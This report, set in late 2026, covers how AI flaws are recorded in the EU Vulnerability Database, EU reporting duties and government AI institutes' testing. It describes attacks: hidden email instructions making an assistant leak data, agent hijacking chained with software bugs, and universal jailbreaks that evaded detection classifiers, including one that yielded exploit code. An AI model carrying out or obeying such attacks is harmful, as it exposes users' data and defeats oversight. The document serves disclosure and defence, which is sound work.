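Each entry has its own identifier, such as EUVD-2025-12670. ENISA also lists any other identifiers, such as a CVE identifier, so that users can match the entry with records elsewhere.

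VulnCheck (2025), a security company with a competing product, tested the database in the week of its launch. On 17 May it counted 264,920 entries on the website, compared with 279,338 valid ones in the US National Vulnerability Database. All 1,270 entries on the database's list of exploited flaws were also on CISA's list of 1,345. Some flaws had two EUVD identifiers. The website still called the service a beta version, although ENISA had announced that it was operational. ENISA may have corrected these problems since, but the test shows that the database largely repackaged US data at launch.

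### Two entries for AI products

Two published flaws closely resemble flaws A and B. The first is in vLLM, an open-source library for running language models. It lets an attacker execute code through the library's integration with another program, Mooncake. The second, known as EchoLeak, let an attacker extract information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work.

The vLLM details below come from Vulners' *EUVD-2025-12670* (2025), which copies the EUVD entry and adds some data. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the EUVD identifier and description for the Copilot flaw, and GCVE (2025) reproduces the underlying CVE record.

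| Field | vLLM (like flaw A) | Microsoft 365 Copilot (like flaw B) |
|---|---|---|
| EUVD identifier | EUVD-2025-12670 | EUVD-2025-18114 |
| CVE identifier | CVE-2025-32444 | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Description | Remote code execution through the Mooncake integration | "Ai command injection" that discloses information over a network |
| Vendor | vllm-project | Microsoft |
| Affected versions | From 0.6.5 up to, but not including, 0.8.5 | "-" |
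| Severity score | 9.8 or 10, depending on the source | 9.3 from Microsoft |
| Forecast of exploitation | 5.4% | 7.2% on 16 November 2026 |

The vLLM entry contains almost everything a company needs to know. It lists version 0.8.4 as affected and version 0.8.5 as fixed, and the severity score is high enough to call for quick action.

The Copilot entry is less useful. Microsoft put a dash where the version number would go, because it runs the service itself and customers have no release to compare. The record omits the underlying model and what Microsoft changed. Microsoft issued the CVE identifier and wrote the one-sentence description, so a customer who wanted to know whether other assistants had the same weakness would have to look for the original research.

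The severity score is also disputed. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3, partly because it judged that an attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component. The National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, which would be too low for the EUVD's critical view. VulnCheck found that the EUVD didn't identify the source of its scores, so a reader wouldn't have known that specialists disagreed.

The forecast is the estimated chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. For the Copilot flaw, it rose from about 0.1% in July 2025 to 7.2% in November 2026, although Microsoft had already recorded an official fix in its score when it published the flaw in June 2025. Customers could probably do little with the higher number.

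### What an entry can't express about a model

An entry for flaw C would have worse problems than the Copilot one. Docs.rs' *euvd 0.2.0*, the documentation for an unofficial program that retrieves EUVD data, lists the fields in a record. They include a description, dates, a severity score, references, vendors, products and versions, but several facts that a model developer would need have no field of their own:

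- **Success rate.** The nearest thing is a component of the severity score that rates an attack's complexity as low or high.
- **The exact model.** The version field accepts text, so a developer could enter a dated model snapshot, but an unannounced change to a hosted model leaves nothing to enter.
- **Settings around the model.** The same model may resist a jailbreak on the developer's website and fail in another company's product, because the standing instructions and output filters differ.
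- **Partial repair.** A version range separates affected releases from fixed ones. It can't show that retraining cut a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 5%.

A finder could put all of this in the description, but other researchers couldn't sort or compare entries by it. If she had submitted statistical evidence through FLARE-AI, someone would have to copy it into the public record by hand.

One entry can name several vendors and products, so the format would suit a jailbreak that affects eight companies. It would also work reasonably well for a backdoor in an open-weight model, because a downloadable file has a name and often a version, though the entry probably wouldn't list all the modified copies other people had made from the file.

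### Finding the AI entries

The EUVD doesn't appear to have an AI category or search filter. According to Docs.rs, users can search the text and filter by severity, forecast, date, product, vendor, assigner and whether attackers have exploited the flaw. To find the vLLM entry, a user would need to know the library's name or guess that its description mentions a model. A search for "prompt injection" could miss the Copilot flaw because Microsoft called it "Ai command injection".

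A standard classification of weaknesses might help, but VulnCheck found that the EUVD left it out. Microsoft's classification of the Copilot flaw isn't specific to AI. In February 2026, the company moved the flaw from command injection to a broader class of injection attacks that includes SQL injection. Someone counting prompt injections by class would therefore have to separate them from many ordinary web bugs.

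When ENISA launched the database, its announcement gave no guidance on AI flaws and no count of AI entries. ENISA's 2026 announcements about the CVE programme discuss frontier AI models as tools that find and exploit vulnerabilities faster. To count the AI entries, a researcher would have to list AI products and search for each one, and would still miss products that contain a model but aren't obviously AI products.

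### Where the four flaws would end up

| Flaw | Would it appear? | What a reader wouldn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| A: code-execution bug in software that runs models | Yes, once someone publishes it with a CVE identifier | Which companies run the software |
| B: prompt injection that makes an assistant leak data | Yes, if the vendor treats it as a flaw in its product; no, if the cause is one company's settings | Whether the same attack works on other assistants |
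| C: jailbreak that works on several developers' models | Probably never | – |
| D: bug in ordinary software that an AI found | Yes, like any other bug | That an AI found it, unless the description says so |

The finder of flaw B should therefore report it to the assistant's vendor first and ask whether the vendor will request a CVE identifier. If the vendor refuses, she can ask the national CSIRT to step in. For flaw C, CERT/CC's notes remain the better public record.

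The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to notify the authorities of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. ENISA built the Single Reporting Platform, which is separate from the EUVD, for these confidential notices. A manufacturer might have to report a flaw there well before the public could read about it in the EUVD.

### ENISA's growing role in the CVE programme

Besides running the database, ENISA has been able to assign CVE identifiers since January 2024. It can assign them to flaws that EU CSIRTs discover, or that people report to the CSIRTs for coordinated disclosure, unless another organisation in the CVE programme is already responsible for the product. Microsoft, for example, issues identifiers for its own products, so ENISA wouldn't normally assign one for Copilot.

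In November 2025 ENISA became a "root" in the CVE programme, an organisation that recruits, trains and supervises others that assign CVE identifiers. ENISA's *Stepping up our role in Vulnerability Management* explains that its responsibilities cover national and EU authorities, CSIRTs and other partners. Before then, many European assigners answered to MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the programme. Existing European assigners can choose to move to ENISA's supervision.

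By about May 2026, ENISA had added four new assigners and taken over seven from MITRE. Of just over 500 assigners worldwide, more than 90 were European organisations eligible to move to ENISA. A few months later, during the Black Hat security conference, ENISA reported 20 assigners, 12 of which it had trained itself. The latest additions were NATO's communications agency and AISLE, an AI and cybersecurity company. ENISA's announcements don't include a comparable total for entries in the EUVD.

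ENISA also wants to become a top-level root in the CVE programme. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026), only CISA and MITRE have this status, which lets them set policy for everyone else. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who leads ENISA's vulnerability services, said in April 2026 that he hoped ENISA would obtain it in 2026 or early 2027. This would put ENISA on the programme's board, which had no European member at the time. If the board ever revises its rules for model-level flaws, ENISA could then argue for fields or identifiers that suit them.

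### Would a European database survive without US funding?

In April 2025, a month before the EUVD opened, CISA extended the US government's contract to fund the CVE programme just before it ran out. Techzine wrote that the security industry had briefly faced the prospect of setting up a replacement within days. Companies use CVE data to decide what to patch, so an interruption would have delayed warnings about both ordinary software and AI products.

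The plan for a European source predated the scare, which strengthened the case for it. In 2022, the NIS2 recitals noted that organisations outside the EU ran the existing databases, and that a European one would provide resilience if those services failed. Several organisations found this argument convincing after the scare. In *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA*, the Dutch vulnerability disclosure institute DIVD explains that it left MITRE's supervision because US budget cuts had shown the danger of relying on one organisation in one country.

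If the CVE programme stopped, the EUVD could only partly replace it. Users could still read existing entries, ENISA could give new flaws EUVD identifiers, and national CSIRTs and vendors could continue to supply advisories. But ENISA would lose its largest source of new entries and would have to check and describe many flaws that other organisations now handle. CISA was still the CVE programme's only sponsor in April 2026, so the programme still depended on US money despite ENISA's larger role. Carvalho described his group at the time as "a very small team" that was hiring.

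A separate European system would have drawbacks too. Julian Brownlow Davies of Bugcrowd told SecurityWeek that it risked fragmentation and that security teams "don't need more databases; they need better signal". ENISA seems to partly agree, since it says it wants to reinforce the shared CVE system rather than split it. A second database with the same fields would preserve the record of flaws like A and D during a US funding crisis, but it wouldn't add the jailbreaks that the first one leaves out.

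## When does EU law require an AI flaw to be reported?

Since 11 September 2026, a company that sells a software or hardware product in the EU has had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. The developers of the largest AI models must report serious harm that their models cause. Neither duty covers a flaw that nobody has exploited. Flaw B (the prompt injection that makes a company's assistant leak data) therefore becomes reportable once an attacker uses it, while flaw C (the jailbreak that works on several developers' models) may never become reportable.

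### Who has to report

The 24-hour reporting duty comes from Article 14 of the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). It applies from September 2026, while most of the law applies from December 2027.

Article 14 applies to manufacturers. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A retailer that puts its own brand on an assistant written by a contractor is therefore the manufacturer. A company that only uses an assistant it bought is not a manufacturer, so in flaw B the duty falls on the assistant's vendor, even though the flaw leaks the company's customers' data.

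The law covers "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware that can connect to a device or network. A product includes any remote processing it needs to perform its functions, if the manufacturer developed that processing or is responsible for it. For example, if a phone app sends each question to the vendor's own servers, the software on those servers is part of the product. A model that the vendor rents from another company probably isn't part of the product, but if the app follows hidden instructions, that is still a weakness in the app.

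A flaw is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's authorised test doesn't count. Attacking somebody else's assistant by emailing it hidden instructions clearly meets the definition.

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an intruder slipping malicious code into an update. A leak through flaw B could count as both an exploited flaw and a severe incident, but the vendor can choose only one on the reporting form. Exploited flaw seems the better choice because other customers' assistants have the same weakness.

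The duty also covers products that were already on sale. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, although companies don't have to search old products for exploited flaws. A manufacturer that knew about an attack before 11 September doesn't have to report it retrospectively, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### A leaking assistant, hour by hour

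Suppose a company with its security team in Dublin sells an email assistant app to businesses in Ireland, France and Germany. On Monday morning a customer complains that some of its records have reached an unknown address. That afternoon the company's engineers find an email with hidden instructions and see in the logs that the assistant followed them.

The complaint alone probably doesn't start the reporting period. Under the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, a manufacturer counts as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. In this case, that happens when the engineers match the email to the logs.

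| Time | Hours since awareness | Event or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | – | A customer complains |
| Monday 14:00 | 0 | Engineers confirm the attack, and the clock starts |
| Tuesday 14:00 | 24 | Early warning due, listing the EU countries where the vendor knows the app is available |
| Wednesday 18:00 | 52 | The vendor stops the app from sending anything to outside addresses |
| Thursday 14:00 | 72 | Fuller notice due, describing the flaw and the attack in general terms and what the vendor and its users can do |
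| Wednesday 18:00, two weeks later | 388 | Final report due, covering severity, impact, the fix and anything known about the attacker |

These deadlines are the latest permitted times, because the law also requires the first two notices "without undue delay". The early warning needs very little technical detail. The *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre tells manufacturers not to delay it to carry out a deep technical analysis.

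The deadline for the final report suits AI flaws fairly well. The report is due within 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available, so the block on outside messages is enough to start the 14 days. If only a complete fix counted, the final report on a prompt injection might never be due. When a vendor has no remedy, the national incident response team (CSIRT) can ask for an interim report.

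It is less clear whether the vendor must report again if the attacker rewords the email and gets past the block. ENISA asks for one notice per exploited vulnerability, and the law doesn't define when a reworded prompt injection counts as a new vulnerability. The vendor could add the new wording to its existing notice and ask the CSIRT whether it wants another.

The vendor also has to tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If it is slow to do so, the CSIRT may tell them instead. The customer whose records leaked may then have to make its own report to a data protection authority, normally within 72 hours.

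### Where the notice goes

The vendor files its notice on the Single Reporting Platform and addresses it to the CSIRT of the country where it makes most of its security decisions, in this case Ireland. According to Mondaq's *It’s LIVE* (2026), no official guidance lists the factors that determine which country this is, and most companies probably make these decisions at an engineering site rather than at headquarters.

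If the vendor can't identify one country, it uses the EU country where it has the most employees. A company with no EU establishment works through a list, starting with the country of its authorised representative and ending with the country where it has the most users. A vendor that chooses the wrong CSIRT may have to file again, so it helps to identify the right one before an attack.

ENISA normally receives the notice at the same time as the Irish CSIRT, which must then pass it without delay to the CSIRTs in France and Germany. *ENISA's 3 August 2026 Update Says CSIRT Validation Is Not a Precondition* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) describes this sharing as a manual step, so the French team may have to wait for an Irish analyst.

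The CSIRTs also give their national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product law, the information those authorities need, so a vendor's notice may reach its regulator. Under Article 17, the mere act of notifying doesn't increase the vendor's liability, but the authority could still investigate the security failure that the notice describes.

If the manufacturer agrees, ENISA adds the publicly known flaw to the EU Vulnerability Database once a fix or workaround is available. ENISA can also help the manufacturer get a CVE identifier. The attack on the assistant might therefore lead to a public record that the manufacturer wouldn't otherwise have requested.

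### When a CSIRT may hold a notice back

The manufacturer can't postpone its own report, but it can ask the CSIRT to delay sharing it. On 11 December 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated act with detailed rules on when a CSIRT may delay sharing. The European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, records that neither the Parliament nor the Council objected and that the act had appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

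Under the Cyber Resilience Act itself, a CSIRT may delay sharing a notice only on justified cybersecurity grounds and only for as long as strictly necessary. It must immediately give ENISA its reasons and say when it expects to share the notice. One possible reason is an ongoing coordinated disclosure, for instance when other vendors are still working on the same weakness in their assistants.

In particularly exceptional cases, ENISA also receives less information. The vendor can indicate one of the following in its 72-hour notice:

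- As far as it knows, attackers have exploited the flaw only in the country of the CSIRT that received the notice.
- Sharing it further would probably harm that country's essential interests.
- Sharing it further would itself create an imminent high risk.

ENISA then sees only general information about the product and the attack until the CSIRT releases the rest. If ENISA suspects a risk to the whole EU market, it can recommend full release but can't order it.

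The last ground could often apply to prompt injection. Turning a description of flaw A (the code-execution bug in software that runs models) into a working attack usually takes some skill, whereas a reader could copy the hidden instructions from flaw B into an email. The law requires only the general nature of the exploit at 72 hours, so the vendor can avoid much of this danger by leaving out the exact wording.

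### What changes if the facts change

If the company sells no app and only lets businesses send text to a model on its servers, Article 14 probably doesn't apply to it, because the law's introductory recitals exclude cloud services that aren't part of a manufacturer's product. The NIS2 Directive's separate rules may apply if the company counts as a cloud provider of sufficient size.

This exception does not cover a phone app that the same developer offers for its chatbot, because the app is a product. The model behind the app is probably part of that product, since the developer built the model and the app wouldn't work without it. An attack on the model through the app could therefore be reportable, even though the same attack through the business service might not be.

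A business that builds its own app on the rented model is the manufacturer of that app and must report attacks on it. This law doesn't yet require the business to tell the model's developer. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to report flaws in a component to whoever makes or maintains it, but a model running on somebody else's servers may not count as a component.

An open-weight model may fall outside the law for two reasons. First, the law defines software as computer code, and model weights are mostly numbers, though developers usually publish code with them, which makes the package look more like software. Second, the law applies only to commercial supply. A free release can be commercial if, for example, the developer uses it to earn money from other services, but a non-profit lab that earns nothing from its model is probably outside the law.

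From 11 December 2027, reporting duties will apply to "stewards", the law's term for foundations and companies that provide sustained support for open-source software. Until then, perhaps only companies that sell products containing a free open-weight model will have to report an attack on it. NCSC Ireland tells manufacturers to report an exploited flaw in a third-party component once they confirm that it affects their own product. If attackers used a backdoor in a popular model, dozens of app makers might have to report it even if its developer did not.

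Finally, suppose a researcher finds flaw C and nobody has used it maliciously. Nobody has to report it, but she may do so voluntarily under Article 15 of the act, which allows anyone to report a vulnerability to a CSIRT or ENISA. Reporting it gives her no new obligations. ENISA tells people who aren't manufacturers to contact the national CSIRT directly, because the platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports. The CSIRT may deal with compulsory notices first.

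It is less clear whether a developer must report the jailbreak once criminals use it, for example to write malware through the developer's chatbot app. A vulnerability is any weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include harm to people other than the system's users. This would support reporting the jailbreak. But people misuse chatbots every day, so developers would have to file constantly if every successful jailbreak counted. A developer could also argue, as it could under the US 2015 sharing act, that a refusal policy isn't a security control.

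### Separate reports under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, which it defines by their results. An AI system's failure must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

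Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The law presumes this risk when training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations. The reporting duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce it a year later.

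The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods. Its signatories promise a first report within:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm.

Signatories also promise updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A provider that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 but can show compliance another way.

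Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. The provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread incidents or serious disruption of infrastructure. Legislators have postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Providers will probably have little to report under Article 73 before those dates.

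| Duty | Who reports | What triggers it | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of connected products | An exploited flaw or a severe security incident | The national CSIRT and ENISA |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | A serious incident | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | The national market surveillance authority |

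The Dublin vendor would probably not have to report the leak under the AI Act, because an email assistant isn't usually a high-risk system and the vendor didn't train the model. The model's developer might have to report the leak if it counted as a breach of data protection rights. But the developer would first have to learn about it, and Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require the vendor, the Irish CSIRT or ENISA to tell the developer or the AI Office.

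A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, and whose paperwork shows this, is also treated as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Commission has been working with the AI Office on joint guidance that will cover incident reporting, and in June it was aiming to adopt the guidance by the end of 2026. The guidance could clarify when companies must file twice, but it can't merge the two legal duties to report.

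### The platform's first months

ENISA opened the platform on 11 September, the day the duty began. Six days earlier, ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) reported that the platform still had no public web address. ENISA published the address the day before the launch, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026).

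The platform's first version was in English only, and companies had to type each notice into a web form because their own software couldn't file it automatically, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). ENISA had also left voluntary reports for later, although its original tender, worth up to €11 million over four years, included them in the initial version.

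The countdown to the second deadline was wrong in some cases too. According to ENISA's guidance, updated on 15 October, the platform set this deadline 48 hours after the early warning instead of 72 hours after the company became aware. If the Dublin vendor sent its early warning at midnight on Monday, the platform would mark the fuller notice overdue at midnight on Wednesday, 14 hours too soon. NCSC Ireland's page also gives 48 hours from the early warning. The legal limit is still 72 hours from awareness, so sending the early warning sooner shouldn't shorten the time a vendor has to file the fuller notice.

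If the platform breaks down, ENISA tells companies to wait and file when it returns. They may contact their CSIRT directly in the meantime. Ireland has set up an emergency email address for declared outages, but an email doesn't satisfy the legal duty.

ENISA upgraded the platform on 20 October and, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, again on 4 November. In October it also added answers for people who had filed by mistake or wondered why ENISA had contacted them after a notice. Companies were evidently using the platform, but ENISA doesn't appear to have published any figures by early December, so we can't tell how many notices involved AI products. ENISA's first report on trends is due by September 2028.

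It is unclear how strictly authorities can punish late reports yet. ComplexDiscovery notes that the article on fines did not take effect early with some of the law's other provisions, so fines appear to start only in December 2027. Mondaq's account describes the reporting duty as enforceable from the first day. Both could be right if authorities can order a company to comply before they can fine it, but no authority seems to have confirmed this. Once the fines apply, they can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can be fined for missing the later ones.

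### Objections and official replies

While the EU was drafting the law, security specialists warned that governments would accumulate details of unpatched flaws. Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse, faces the same objection, which is that the collection would attract thieves and a government might use it for its own hacking.

The law's design partly addresses the security risk of reporting unpatched flaws. Companies must report only flaws that attackers already know about, and their early notices need only describe the flaws in general terms. CSIRTs and ENISA must follow strict security rules when sharing information about unpatched flaws, and may share it only with people who need to know. Before the reporting platform launched, an outside contractor, national CSIRTs and the EU institutions' cybersecurity service tested its security.

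These precautions reduce the value of a theft, but they don't settle the concern about government hacking, because Articles 14 to 17 don't forbid a member state from using a reported flaw for intelligence. CISA, by contrast, keeps reports made through its coordinated disclosure process out of the US government's decisions about which flaws to keep secret.

Companies may also report too much. The 24-hour limit encourages them to file before they understand an attack, and a single flaw in a common component can lead every manufacturer that uses it to file a notice. As a rough illustration, ComplexDiscovery counted 19 additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws between 26 August and 4 September. If ten manufacturers had to report each one, the CSIRTs would have received about 190 notices in ten days.

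The Commission's awareness test helps companies because they don't have to report a mere suspicion. But small companies may struggle to reach a confident answer quickly. ENISA told the Commission's expert group that the small and medium-sized firms it surveyed were weakest in incident response and product lifecycle management. An AI start-up with two engineers would have to investigate the leak, stop it, warn its customers and complete the form in the same few days.

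Companies also complain about reporting the same event several times. In September 2024, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE's *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* asked the Commission to prevent duplicate reports, minimise duties for older products, and align the meaning of "becoming aware" with the guidelines on personal data breaches. The Commission largely granted the last request. The technology consultancy Star describes the Commission's test for awareness as the same reasoning that applies to data breaches. The Commission didn't exempt older products.

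One event can still lead to duplicate reports. The law firm DLA Piper warned in August that a single event could trigger the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2, the financial sector's DORA rules and data protection law, each with its own threshold. If the Dublin vendor's customer were a bank, the vendor could end up reporting the leaked email to the CSIRT, while the bank reported the same email to its financial regulator and to the data protection authority.

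The Commission's longer-term plan is a single entry point for incident reports, which it proposed in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. ENISA would run it, building on the Single Reporting Platform. A company could file there under NIS2, DORA, data protection law and some other rules, and the system would send the information to the right authorities. The Parliament and the Council have to approve the plan. Lawyers were still describing separate filings when the Single Reporting Platform opened in September.

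As proposed, the entry point would simplify reporting more for the bank than for the model developer. The Commission's plan doesn't include the AI Act's serious-incident reports, so the AI Office would still depend on a separate report from the developer.

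## What do government AI institutes do with the flaws they are shown?

The government AI institutes in the UK and the US look for flaws themselves, whereas the EU's AI Office waits for developers to report serious harm. The institutes test models under voluntary agreements, tell the developer privately what they found, and often test again after a fix. Neither institute appears to take flaw reports from the public. There is also no public evidence that either warns other developers, which is the step that matters most for flaw C (the jailbreak that works on several developers' models).

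### The two institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced AI models before and after release. It is part of the Cabinet Office, according to *AI Security Institute*, its page on the government's website. UK AISI lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Its work includes telling officials in the UK and allied governments about new risks. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

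The US institute is part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Nearly everything published about its work with developers predates this change and uses the name CAISI.

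The US institute tests commercial models for "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also checks AI systems from rival countries for backdoors and other covert behaviour. Neither institute is a regulator, so neither can order a developer to fix a flaw.

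### How the institutes come by flaws

Most publicly described flaws come from the institutes' own tests, and developers give the testers far more access than an outside researcher gets. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI received unreleased prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, versions of models with some guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance for its work on biological misuse. OpenAI also let the testers read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and switched off the account bans that their tests would normally have triggered.

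Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers could also see the scores of its classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Unlike an outsider, who learns only that the chatbot refused, a tester who can see the score knows how close an attempt came to getting through and can improve the next one.

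This access makes testing much faster, but it also turns up weaknesses that an ordinary attacker might never find. OpenAI said this was true of some of UK AISI's findings.

Public competitions are a second source. UK AISI helped with and judged the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, in which contestants attacked AI agents. According to the business magazine Raconteur, the institute's tests had covered 22 anonymised models and 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards. They had found every model vulnerable and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, roughly one for every 29 attempts.

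The institutes also work with outside specialists, mostly to improve the tests. UK AISI studied cyber evaluations with the security firm Irregular, and in 2024 it offered a bounty for new ways of measuring dangerous capabilities. The developers hire their own red teams (people paid to attack a system), including FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release.

Finally, a company can bring a flaw to the government. Amazon seems to have done this in June 2026, when its findings reached the government. An Amazon spokesperson told Fox Business that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

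### Can a member of the public report a flaw?

Neither institute appears to have a form, an address or a published process for flaw reports from the public. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* is for people seeking jobs, guest researcher posts or non-profit collaborations. UK AISI offers research grants and publishes its tools. Someone could still email either one a jailbreak, but neither has promised to check such a report, reply by a certain date or keep the sender anonymous.

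The institutes don't appear to publish directions to another channel either, so the finder has to use the usual ones: VINCE for flaw A (the code-execution bug in software that runs models), the assistant's vendor for flaw B (the prompt injection that makes a company's assistant leak data), and the developers' own programmes or CERT/CC for flaw C.

Developers' programmes are patchy. OpenAI invites reports of vulnerabilities through its bug bounty, and Anthropic accepts cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI tried other developers' channels for an article in AI Frontiers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, and got only an automated reply. Google's chatbot lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but they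 cannot describe the method they used and get no acknowledgement.

If xAI or Google ignored a researcher, she would have good reason to approach CAISI, which has agreements to test both companies' models. But she might not be free to do so if she had first joined a developer's paid programme. OpenAI's rules for its biological bounty put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want such agreements to include an exception that lets researchers tell governments.

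### From finding to fix

Developers have described four cases in some detail:

| Case | Who found the flaws | What the developer did | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Fixed two vulnerabilities within one business day | Not described |
| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, May to August 2025 | UK AISI | Triaged more than a dozen reports | Repeated rounds, with meetings about once a week |
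| Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, to September 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Patched some weaknesses and redesigned the system because of another | Repeated, on updated versions |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon's researchers | Trained a new classifier in under three weeks | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards |

ChatGPT Agent uses a computer on someone's behalf, including on websites where that person has logged in. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how it was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two conventional software vulnerabilities, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections.

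The team then combined the two bugs with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which an attacker uses planted text to control an agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately.

Many security teams would have missed this. A team that handles only software might have closed the report on the two bugs as unexploitable, as CAISI nearly did, and a team that handles only model behaviour might never have received it. The case has elements of both flaw A and flaw B, and it took people trained in both software and model behaviour to see that the combination was serious.

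OpenAI could make the repair in a day partly because it runs the product itself, so no customer had to install anything.

The biological work with UK AISI was slower and less conclusive. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. This continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product's code or settings, change how it enforced its policies, or retrain its classifiers. OpenAI also built special configurations for the testers based on what they had already found.

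OpenAI reported that, in UK AISI's view, the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, the testers could still find universal attacks, but these now required sophisticated techniques and set off many automatic warnings. An ordinary user would probably have lost their account before succeeding. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the reports it considered closed.

Anthropic patched several attacks individually. But when testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's detection systems, the company restructured its safeguards to fix the underlying weakness, because a patch would have left similar attacks possible. It was in daily contact with the institutes at critical times. Anthropic thinks public bounties and expert teams complement each other, because bounties bring in many varied reports while experts find the complex attacks.

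These accounts come from companies describing their own good conduct, and the institutes have published few figures. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's research led to security improvements, then refers readers to the two companies' posts.

### When the government hears first

The Fable 5 case went differently because the finding reached the government, and the government acted, before Anthropic had a fix. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. That day Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, said on X that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Within hours of getting access, they had obtained malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, they sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps with software tools.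 The testing must therefore have started before the release.

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that Amazon's researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. It is unclear whether the UK finding also contributed to the decision. Anthropic couldn't immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

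The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes Anthropic calling it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could spot the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a harsher account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

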